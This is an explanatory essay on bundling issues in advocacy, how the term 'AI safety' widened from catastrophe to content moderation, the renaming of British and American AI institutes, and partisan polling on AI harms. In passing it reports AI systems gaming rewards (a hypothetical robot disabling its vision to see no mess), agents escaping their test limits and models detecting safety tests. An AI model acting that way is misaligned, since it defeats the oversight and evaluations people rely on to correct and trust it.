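Some American climate activists went beyond offering new reasons for climate policy and combined it with other policies, as in the Green New Deal. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist and colleagues (2020) tested this approach with 2,476 Americans. They used conjoint experiments, which randomly vary the parts of a proposal. Because everything else also varies at random, the difference in average support between packages with and without a job guarantee, for example, is the effect of the guarantee.

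The researchers tested 40 climate, social and economic policies in this way. According to Auburn University's summary for a talk by Bergquist, affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage and a job guarantee all made climate packages more popular. Economic and social policies increased support particularly among people of colour. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises climate campaigners, says packages with a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs had 6 to 14 percentage points more support than packages with no economic policy.

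A later experiment was less encouraging. *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, from UC Santa Barbara, reports on a survey of 2,521 American adults about four climate policies. Some people saw a climate policy alone, while others saw it paired with a policy for infrastructure spending, economic redistribution, social justice, or a pause in new environmental regulations.

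Anthropocene's *When it comes to climate action, beware the policy bundle* (2024) describes four kinds of policy that were added to climate policy, none of which clearly increased support. Packages with infrastructure or redistribution were about as popular as climate policy alone. Adding social justice policies, such as race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts, reduced support among conservatives and moderates and did not raise it among liberals. Adding a pause in regulations lost support among liberals and moderates without attracting conservatives. This narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, but only by making climate policy less popular overall.

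The two experiments tested different additions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Voters may like a job guarantee and be indifferent to higher taxes on the wealthy, though both are meant to help people with less money. An AI group can't infer from either result that adding "economic policy" to its message would help. It would have to find out whether voters who don't yet support it want wage insurance in particular, and whether its existing supporters would accept it.

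Packages can also change what people notice about a policy. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* reports an experiment with 9,115 people in the United States and Germany. Participants thought packages would do more to reduce pollution but would also restrict their lives more, and complicated packages could make them focus on the costly parts. Even so, popular measures could increase support for a package that also contained unpopular ones. Independent AI tests are already popular and would cost most voters little, so they need this help less than a fuel tax does. A voter who likes the tests might hesitate if the bill also included taxes to pay for wage insurance.

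People who support a package may not support every part of it. Suppose 50% of voters would back an AI testing law alone and 60% would back it together with wage insurance. The extra 10% may want only the insurance. If the Senate removed the insurance from the bill, the campaign could lose those supporters just before the vote.

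## How did “AI safety” come to include content moderation?

Researchers, companies and governments each broadened the term "AI safety" for their own reasons. Nobody planned the result, whereas climate activists deliberately put a job guarantee beside their climate policies. Within about ten years, a phrase that had mostly meant preventing catastrophe could also refer to the ethnicity of people in an AI-generated image. It had become a kind of umbrella message, but nobody had agreed which harms it covered.

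### From catastrophe to a cleaning robot

According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), only a small group used the term for most of the decade before 2024, and they worried about largely theoretical catastrophes. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields.

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the term a less alarming meaning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, in which a system does something harmful and unexpected instead of what its designer intended. They noted that public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought such extreme cases could lead to imprecise speculation, so they used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example.

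The robot illustrates five research problems. It might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. It should check before throwing out something people may want, but it can't ask about everything. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. A method it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

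A researcher who would never have written about extinction could work on any of these. The definition of an accident didn't mention catastrophe, so it also fitted harms that AI ethics researchers studied. Suppose a company designs a program to find the best job applicants, and the program learns from old hiring records to reject women. That would count as an accident because the designers didn't expect the harmful result.

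Amodei and colleagues didn't go that far. They listed fairness, privacy, abuse and several other subjects under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", which could mean that fairness was part of safety or only related to it. They also gave an early example of a problem content moderators would now recognise, in which a language model produces offensive text and rates the text, with high confidence, as acceptable.

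In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks had missed. The 2016 definition, chosen partly to avoid speculation about superintelligence, had made it easier to discuss present harms as safety problems.

### Trust and safety teams

Technology companies already used the word "safety" for the work of their trust and safety teams, which handle fraud, abuse and harmful posts. Much of that work is content moderation, which means deciding what people may publish. De, Lima and Zou (2026) note in *What is Safety?* that social media companies published safety pages as they expanded, and that researchers have studied how those companies handle the tension between safety and free speech. This meaning of safety was therefore politically contentious before chatbots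 became popular.

The two meanings came together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI laboratories gained a mass audience. Social networks moderate what their users write, but a chatbot company also has to decide what its own product will write. It can train the model to refuse both a request for a racist joke and a request for help with a biological weapon. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, a glossary from October 2026, uses "safety training" to mean teaching a model to recognise harmful requests of any kind.

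Companies also combined the staff. Albergotti reports that by March 2024, Google had moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its trust and safety team. People who feared catastrophe were also working on related problems. Users kept finding ways around chatbots' restrictions, and the Center for AI Safety helped research a possible alternative called "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that less depends on those restrictions.

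De and colleagues analysed 75 documents about safety from three chatbot companies. They found that the companies presented risk as wide-ranging and urgent, and spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. De and colleagues count inclusion, equitable access and accountability as parts of safety, so they were always likely to find the companies' version inadequate.

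### The first government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes with wide remits in November 2023. The British government's introduction to its institute, quoted in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), listed manipulation, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. For the Bletchley Park summit that month, the government sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The American institute's mandate included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills.

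Earlier in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, had urged the British government to define AI safety broadly. The institute's list of harms included crashes by self-driving cars, discriminatory hiring programs, misinformation and poor conditions for workers who help produce AI.

The institutes' remits resembled frame extension, except that no single movement controlled the frame. John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at the University of Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to cover human rights and the United Nations' development goals. He called this "pretty much all values under the sun".

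### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual broadening of what harm-related words mean. A word spreads horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of harm, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. It spread horizontally to adults in workplaces and to messages online, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

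Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has spread in both directions in discussions of AI. They measure this spread from the definition used in safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment. There, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the acceptable level depends on what the system is for. Harm to health mainly means death, physical injury and serious psychological injury such as trauma.

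Safety now covers more kinds of harm than this baseline, including systemic injustice such as biased hiring and damage to democracy. It also covers milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as the anxiety that a manipulative chatbot might cause. Both changes helped make content moderation part of safety, because it deals with fake news that undermines an election, which is a new kind of harm, and offensive language, which is a milder one. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety tests to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because these might affect wellbeing.

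Extinction risk is also a horizontal addition on this account. That is awkward for anyone who thinks extinction is the true subject of AI safety and bias an intruder, because both are new by the engineers' standard. Fearnley and Habli classify extinction risk this way because existential risk covers the loss of human autonomy and of the chance to create a worthwhile future, as well as death. But death is hardly a new concern. An engineer who counts one death from faulty brakes as a safety failure would have to count eight billion deaths from a faulty AI system. The larger difference is in the evidence, since engineers can study brakes that have failed, but no AI system has ever caused an extinction.

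The baseline also isn't where the term "AI safety" began. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with safety in AI, so their comparison reflects a difference between two fields as well as a change over time. Their history is compatible with Albergotti's because he traces the phrase, which started with catastrophe and spread to bias, while they trace the ordinary engineering idea of safety, which spread to both.

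Fearnley and Habli describe two benefits of the spread, though they don't say whether it is progress. The first is that risk managers who use a wider concept of safety look for more of the ways a system can hurt people, and for how those harms interact. The second concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When safety can mean many things, a company has to specify which harms it has considered and why it accepted some risks and not others. But this works only if someone can insist on the details, as a regulator can by rejecting a vague safety case. A voter who hears a senator promise "AI safety" on the radio can't ask which kind he means.

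The costs they describe include quarrels over what belongs in the field and a discipline overloaded with preventing almost every bad outcome. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept may become "operationally meaningless". They also mention "safetywashing", or presenting a general improvement in a model as an advance in safety. For example, if a new chatbot makes fewer offensive remarks only because it understands language better, its maker could call it safer even though nobody has learned how to control it.

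### The dispute of March 2024

In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, reported that advocates feared such incidents would hurt the whole AI safety movement. He doesn't say who at Google was responsible, so his report isn't evidence that a safety team made the mistake. But because people had begun to treat the ethnic mix of generated images as a safety matter, critics could blame "safety" for the result. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, said the confusion of terms was deliberate and benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

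In early March, a committee that advised the White House held a panel on what AI safety should cover. One attendee told Semafor that the wider definition grouped content moderation, an inherently political subject, with nonpolitical ones such as preventing biological attacks. The danger was that AI safety would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because he thought the two problems needed different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, also asked for precision: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

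Aguirre's position was consistent with his organisation's open letter of a year earlier, which had covered propaganda, jobs and loss of control together. An umbrella message can be much clearer than an umbrella term. The letter named each danger, so readers could accept one and reject another, while someone who hears only "AI safety" has to guess what the speaker is worried about.

Yudkowsky also guessed that people who worked on bias were widening the term to kill efforts to prevent extinction, but the history suggests more likely explanations. Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness as a related problem in 2016, and chatbot companies had practical reasons to manage several kinds of harmful output together. Some ethics researchers questioned whether the "AI safety" community contributed anything, rather than trying to take it over.

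Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denied that anyone had widened the term. She said academic researchers and then trust and safety teams had defined safety broadly from the start, and that the British institute had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. She cited a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris included young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers under safety. Nelson said all these issues had some support from both parties.

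Nelson was right that companies used "safety" broadly before ChatGPT. But a moderator who removed threats from a social network in 2015 would probably not have called that work "AI safety", and Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the public often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. The British institute was also broader than Nelson suggested, since it listed societal harms.

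Albergotti sided with those who wanted separate terms. He compared the situation to asking the US agency that protects workers from physical harm to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. He thought combining such tasks would expose work on biological and nuclear weapons to toxic politics. His comparison supports separate offices more than separate terms, since a government can have several offices that each deal with some kind of safety.

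### New names

Some people who feared extinction had been unhappy with the term for longer. In October 2022, Nate Soares argued in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that developers could already build AI that was "safe" in the sense that it wouldn't destroy the world. He said the hard part was building AI that was both safe and capable enough to matter.

By March 2023, MIRI (2023), the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, had published a post on its website about an "AI notkilleveryoneism" problem. The term clearly doesn't refer to stopping chatbots from being rude. But a minister would struggle to use it in a speech, and it doesn't cover the fear that AI will take power from humans without killing them all. The term can't have been a reaction to the Gemini pictures, which came almost a year later.

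In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in his department covered.

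Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that security had been its focus from the start. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also worked on whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that a range of harms would now go unaddressed. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worried that "under the banner of security" officials would approve systems after only superficial checks.

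The word "security" could have excluded extinction risk too. De and colleagues quote definitions of security as protection from deliberate threats, such as an adversary, and of safety as protection from any situation likely to cause harm. The cleaning robot's accidents aren't a security problem in this sense. Neither is an AI system that escapes control, unless one treats the system as the adversary. Meyer thought the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI running amok. Kyle's letter, written about ten days later, suggests otherwise, because near the end he warned that risks might come from the models themselves.

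In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center would examine. It also mentions covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, but not loss of control over American ones.

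| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name from 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Early remit included | Weapons, loss of control, misinformation, bias | Nuclear weapons, privacy, workforce skills |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Risks named at the change | Weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, risks from the models themselves | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, adversaries' AI systems |
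| What the minister rejected | A focus on bias or freedom of speech | "Censorship and regulations" |

Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. FedScoop wrote that the institute's main role looked largely unchanged. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition with other countries. Both could be right, since the staff might run the same tests for a government less inclined to act on the results.

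### Did the wider meaning cause the backlash?

The order of events makes it look as if the wider meaning of "AI safety" helped turn governments against the term. In March 2024, someone at the White House committee's panel warned that AI safety could become synonymous with "woke AI". Within 15 months the British and American governments had both dropped the word "safety", Kyle had distanced the British institute from work on bias, and Lutnick had distanced the American one from censorship. Those subjects would have been harder to bring up if the institutes had only ever studied weapons and loss of control.

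But Lutnick's complaint was that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". So he was suspicious of the same appeal to national security that the British had adopted to make their institute sound less contentious. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and spoke at length against being too risk-averse. An institute devoted entirely to extinction risk would have been even easier for him to attack in that speech.

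Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has attacked AI groups and bills whether or not they use the label "safety." In July 2024, he proposed amendments to a bill to establish the American AI Safety Institute in law. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that he was trying to undo protections in President Biden's executive order on AI. He later investigated the Future of Privacy Forum. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls it a "woke AI nonprofit" and links it to a political agenda of policing speech and writing DEI principles into AI.

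By the time IAPP published *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, Cruz seemed to oppose federal AI measures in general, including a bipartisan proposal for a certification system. But he didn't object to the word "safety" when the subject was children. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he welcomed the Senate's approval of the Kids Online Safety Act and wanted to go further.

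A narrow subject doesn't guarantee success either, as Governor Newsom's veto of California's bill on catastrophic risk showed.

Opponents of AI regulation would probably have attacked the institutes under any name, though perhaps with less support. The broader meaning of "AI safety" seems to have had more influence on what the institutes gave up. Britain could drop bias and still keep its tests for weapons and loss of control, so the people who had most wanted a broad definition lost the most. Extinction campaigners kept much of the work they cared about in Britain, but lost the name they had started with. Neither government set up an institute with a narrow remit, so nobody can check what would have happened to one.

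### How people use the term in late 2026

"AI safety" still has both its wide and narrow meanings. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, Rough (2026) calls AI safety an emerging concept. She covers medical tools that work less well for ethnic minorities, criminals who use AI, and a superintelligence that might threaten humanity's existence.

The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers a similar range of topics. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the 220-page report discusses deepfakes, job loss and biological weapons. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) also lists effects on the environment and on people's ability to think for themselves. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI describes its *AI safety* page as news about "risks from advanced AI". In December 2026 the page listed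 a story about models that detect safety tests, but also stories about AI-written LinkedIn posts and Amazon's rules for AI toys.

Other speakers use the term more narrowly. The MP who opened a House of Commons debate in December 2025, with help from the campaign group PauseAI, defined AI safety as the possibility that AI systems could directly harm or kill people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent to the AI minister in September 2026, began with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits. That summer's incidents gave politicians a real case that fit the older meaning.

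British ministers combine content rules with tests of advanced models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question to the minister Kanishka Narayan about how the government was helping companies to design safety into their products. Narayan first cited the Online Safety Act, which makes many AI services more responsible for their users' safety, and then the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still uses the word "safety", describing its tests as covering areas critical to "national security and public safety".

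The ambiguity also affects legislation. Rough reports that the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but that the government hasn't introduced them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, though it had not used them by October. If someone campaigning about extinction risk asks a British minister for an "AI safety law", the minister can truthfully reply that Parliament has already passed one.

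## Do some AI harms belong to one political party?

Neither American party clearly owns AI as an issue, but some of the harms in an umbrella message divide the parties much more than others. In 2026 most Democrats and most Republicans expected AI to destroy jobs and wanted the government to keep it under human control, but the parties disagreed sharply about whether it would increase inequality. Bias and content moderation are the most openly partisan subjects, because President Trump and his allies have used them to criticize the left. A campaigner who needs senators from both parties to vote for a testing law therefore has to consider which other harms to mention.

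### Issue ownership and its lookalikes

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, studied American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports and voters' own lists of important problems. He expected candidates to stress different problems because politicians prefer subjects on which their party has the better reputation, and he found that they did. Election results tended to follow the problems that worried voters most.

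If voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to handle AI, a leaflet that made voters care more about AI would help Democratic candidates, even if it never mentioned a party. A Republican senator who agreed with the leaflet would still have a reason to talk about something else.

Some AI harms might belong to one party because they fall under issues that party already owns. According to Warner, in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*, voters trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defence and low taxes. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to build a weapon is a defence problem, and help for unemployed clerks is part of the safety net. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that American parties neither perform better on the issues they own nor offer more popular policies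 on them, but they do pass more laws and spend more money on those issues when in power.

A word can signal a speaker's politics even when neither party owns the subject. A Republican who reads about "algorithmic injustice" may guess that a Democrat wrote the leaflet, whatever she thinks of either party's competence on AI. Voters can also adopt their party leaders' opinions. Someone who trusts neither party to deal with AI might still dismiss extinction warnings because Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". A campaigner can replace a loaded word, but to counter a party leader he probably needs a speaker whom that leader's voters trust. Ownership is harder for him to change because it depends on what people think of the parties.

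Issue ownership is also hard to measure. *Issue Ownership* (van der Brug, 2017) argues that people's views of a party's competence largely reflect whether they already like the party and agree with its policies. So a party that voters rate as best on AI may only be popular in general.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls in 2026 differed widely on which party voters trust more to handle AI. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported an NBC News survey in which the parties were almost level and most people chose neither. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* had Democrats slightly ahead in April. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only area with good news for Republicans, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*, a Chinese-language report on the same poll, put the Republican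 lead at two points, within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats 13 points ahead.

| Poll in 2026 | Democrats better | Republicans better | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | – |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | – |
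| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 26% | 19% | 49% |

Much of the variation comes from the answers each poll offered. In the Fox News poll, 97% of voters picked a party, compared with 39% in the NBC poll, where they could say that neither party was doing a good job or that both were about the same. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports that in October only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

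The Democrats' lead on AI in two of these polls also seems to reflect their general popularity. Quinnipiac found them 12 points ahead in the race for the House of Representatives and 13 points ahead on AI. In ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), they led by eight points in the House race among registered voters and by seven on AI among all adults. Quinnipiac gave them a much larger lead on health care, 24 points, and that issue does seem to belong to them. The New York Times/Siena result doesn't fit this pattern, since Democrats led there on the economy, living costs, immigration and the deficit but not on AI.

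That poll also found large differences by age. Republicans were 15 points ahead on AI among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those aged 18 to 29. A campaigner on a university campus could easily conclude that AI was a Democratic issue.

### How the parties differ on each harm

Voters who trust neither party on AI can still disagree about what AI will do. The first three rows of this table come from the October poll, as reported by The Pulse of NH, and the last row comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

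| What people expect from AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions without it | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 75% | 68% | 7 |

#### Bias and censorship

Both parties complain about biased AI, but they mean different things. Democrats have generally talked about software that discriminates against women or ethnic minorities. Trump and his allies say developers train AI to give progressive answers.

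Trump made the second complaint official policy in July 2025 with an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that could distort them. One of its examples was Google's Gemini, which had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the founding fathers, in the pictures it made.

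The order directly covered only what the government buys, but it is the clearest case of a politician making bias and content rules a partisan issue, because it treated some company measures against discrimination as the problem. That December, Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* called the order Trump's "most notably robust regulation" of AI. It is unconfirmed whether the order still applies unchanged in late 2026 and how strictly agencies enforce it.

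The inequality figures are only an indirect guide to what voters think about bias, because economic inequality can grow without any discrimination. They may not be stable either. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that more than 4 in 10 voters in both parties expected AI to widen the income gap, which it called rare agreement. The 30-point gap between the parties ten months later may reflect a real change, or the phrase "high risk" may have brought out a disagreement about how bad inequality is.

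The evidence that AI censorship is a Republican issue is mostly complaints from Republican politicians such as Senator Cruz and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Democrats seldom call content moderation censorship, so a campaigner who promised to stop AI censorship would probably sound Republican.

#### Misinformation

People in both parties can agree that AI spreads lies while disagreeing about which statements are lies. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 65% of Americans thought AI would increase the spread of false information. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) described worry about AI's future effects as fairly consistent across the parties, but gave no party figures for the question about false information.

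The remedy for misinformation is more divisive than the harm. A conservative who reads in a leaflet that AI spreads false news may agree but wonder who will decide what is false. A campaigner could avoid some of that suspicion by using an example such as a cloned voice that tricks a grandmother into sending money, because stopping that scam doesn't require anyone to rule on a political claim.

#### Job loss

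Concern about AI-driven job loss is common in both parties, but Democrats have overtaken Republicans. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By June 2026, the Democratic figure had risen 17 points to 75%, while the Republican figure had hardly moved. In the October poll, majorities of both parties also said there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs.

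Their leaders differ more, but Republican politicians disagree with each other about job losses from AI at least as much as they disagree with Democrats. Trump told NBC early in 2026 that people had predicted the same about the internet and robots, and that "if you're smart" you end up doing great. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed a law in November 2025 that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

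The populist script from Blue Rose Research may have moved voters towards Democrats because its promises sounded like Democratic policies. Someone who wants Republican support could keep the warning and leave out the promises.

#### Harm to children

Concern about children probably comes closest to being shared across parties, although the evidence is weaker than it is for jobs. Engagious found this concern in both its conservative and liberal groups, and it did well in Seismic's message test, but neither result comes from a national poll broken down by party.

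Politicians from both parties have also backed measures to protect children online. Even Cruz supported the Kids Online Safety Act. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. The left-wing campaign group Demand Progress cited chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves when it urged Democratic leaders to defend state AI laws.

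#### Weapons and China

China is the subject most likely to make an AI message sound Republican. In the AP-NORC survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries like China is highly important. Trump also cites competition with China as his reason for opposing an AI slowdown. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did unusually well with Trump voters in Seismic's test, as one would expect if voters see defence as a Republican issue.

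However, fear of China can support warnings about AI as well as arguments for building it faster. Engagious found conservatives more worried than liberals that other countries would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters, including majorities in both parties, chose careful AI development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found a majority for stricter rules even if they meant losing America's lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who calls herself "kind of moderate", told the Associated Press that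 she couldn't see why competition with China should stop Americans from being more humane about AI.

#### Extinction

The 16-point gap on extinction is too large to be sampling error, and it seems to have grown. In April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said in a University of Massachusetts poll that AI would threaten the future of humanity, a 7-point gap. But a threat to humanity's future is vaguer than a high risk of extinction, so the two gaps don't establish a trend.

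Since 2021, Pew has used the same wording to ask whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the parties have changed places. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned. The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats. Between 2023 and June 2026, concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party.

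This could mean that the most committed voters were following their leaders, since Trump returned to office in 2025 and promoted AI, or that Democrats distrust any technology his government oversees. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, ten points more than the public as a whole. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, which a poll can't, by telling a random half of Republicans what Trump has said before asking about the risk.

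Republicans don't follow Trump on everything. In October 2026, 58% of them opposed a new data centre in their own community, although he strongly supports building them. Most Republicans also thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control.

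A campaigner might therefore do better with "keep AI under human control" than with "prevent human extinction". Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that ensuring human control was a highly important task for the government. Some may not have been thinking of runaway machines, but people can support human control without accepting the forecast of extinction, which Trump has ridiculed.

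### Agreement on rules

Voters divide less over whether to regulate AI than over some of its dangers. In the University of Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party made no significant difference after controlling for characteristics such as age, income and ideology. But ideology is closely tied to party, so controlling for it may also remove much of the partisan divide.

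The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Majorities of both parties wanted the government to do more, and the 24-point gap between them is about how much more.

Congress showed similar agreement in July 2025, the month of Trump's order. Republican leaders had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into his tax and spending bill. States that regulated anyway would have lost some federal funding. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

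Proposing specific rules may help to keep that agreement, because conservatives in the Engagious groups backed the same rules as liberals but were wary of "more regulation" in general. The wording of a demand, like the choice of harms, can therefore associate a message with one party.

One party can benefit from an issue even when voters in both parties agree on it. CBS News found in its November 2026 exit polls that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet most voters who opposed one backed Democrats. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, both Democrats, won after making data centres central to their campaigns. Many of their supporters would have voted Democratic anyway, but if only one party's candidates keep raising the subject, voters could come to see it as that party's issue.

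### Can one partisan item spoil a list?

A Republican who reads an umbrella message about jobs, children, loss of control and biased hiring may ignore the part about bias. She may instead conclude from it that the writer is a Democrat and distrust the rest of the message, which would do far more damage.

Suppose she judges each item from 0 to 10 and her opinion of the leaflet is the average.

| | Jobs | Children | Loss of control | Bias | Average |
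|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet without bias | 7 | 8 | 5 | – | 6.67 |
| She doubts only the bias claim | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| She also distrusts the writer | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The second row shows ordinary dilution, which any weak argument could cause. In the third row, she thinks less of claims that haven't changed. A very weak argument and a partisan one might lower the average equally, so a researcher who asked only about the whole leaflet couldn't tell which had happened. He would have to ask how convincing she found the paragraph on jobs.

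Including a partisan issue can also win support. A Democrat may trust a leaflet on AI harm more because it mentions bias, and a group that wants donations from Democrats might accept losing Republican support. A group that needs Republican votes in the Senate would find that loss harder to accept.

The climate packages became less popular when researchers added race and gender quotas, which suggests that the danger is real. But the people in that experiment were judging policies that the package would introduce, so they could oppose quotas on their merits without thinking any worse of the climate policy. A leaflet that mentions biased hiring doesn't commit the reader to quotas.

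Recent AI message tests don't show whether a campaigner can safely add bias and misinformation, the two harms most likely to provoke conservatives, to a broad message. Seismic tested one theme at a time. Engagious found a list that worked with both conservatives and liberals, which shows that a broad message can appeal to both sides, but the list left out those two harms.

A proper test would randomly give people one of three leaflets, all covering jobs, children and loss of control. The first would add nothing, the second would add a case of biased hiring in neutral words, such as "a program rejected qualified applicants because of their sex", and the third would describe the same case as "systemic injustice". If Republicans found the paragraph on jobs less convincing only in the third leaflet, the wording would be the problem. If they also found it less convincing in the second, the problem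 would be the subject itself, and rewording would not help much.

### Britain and the American party system

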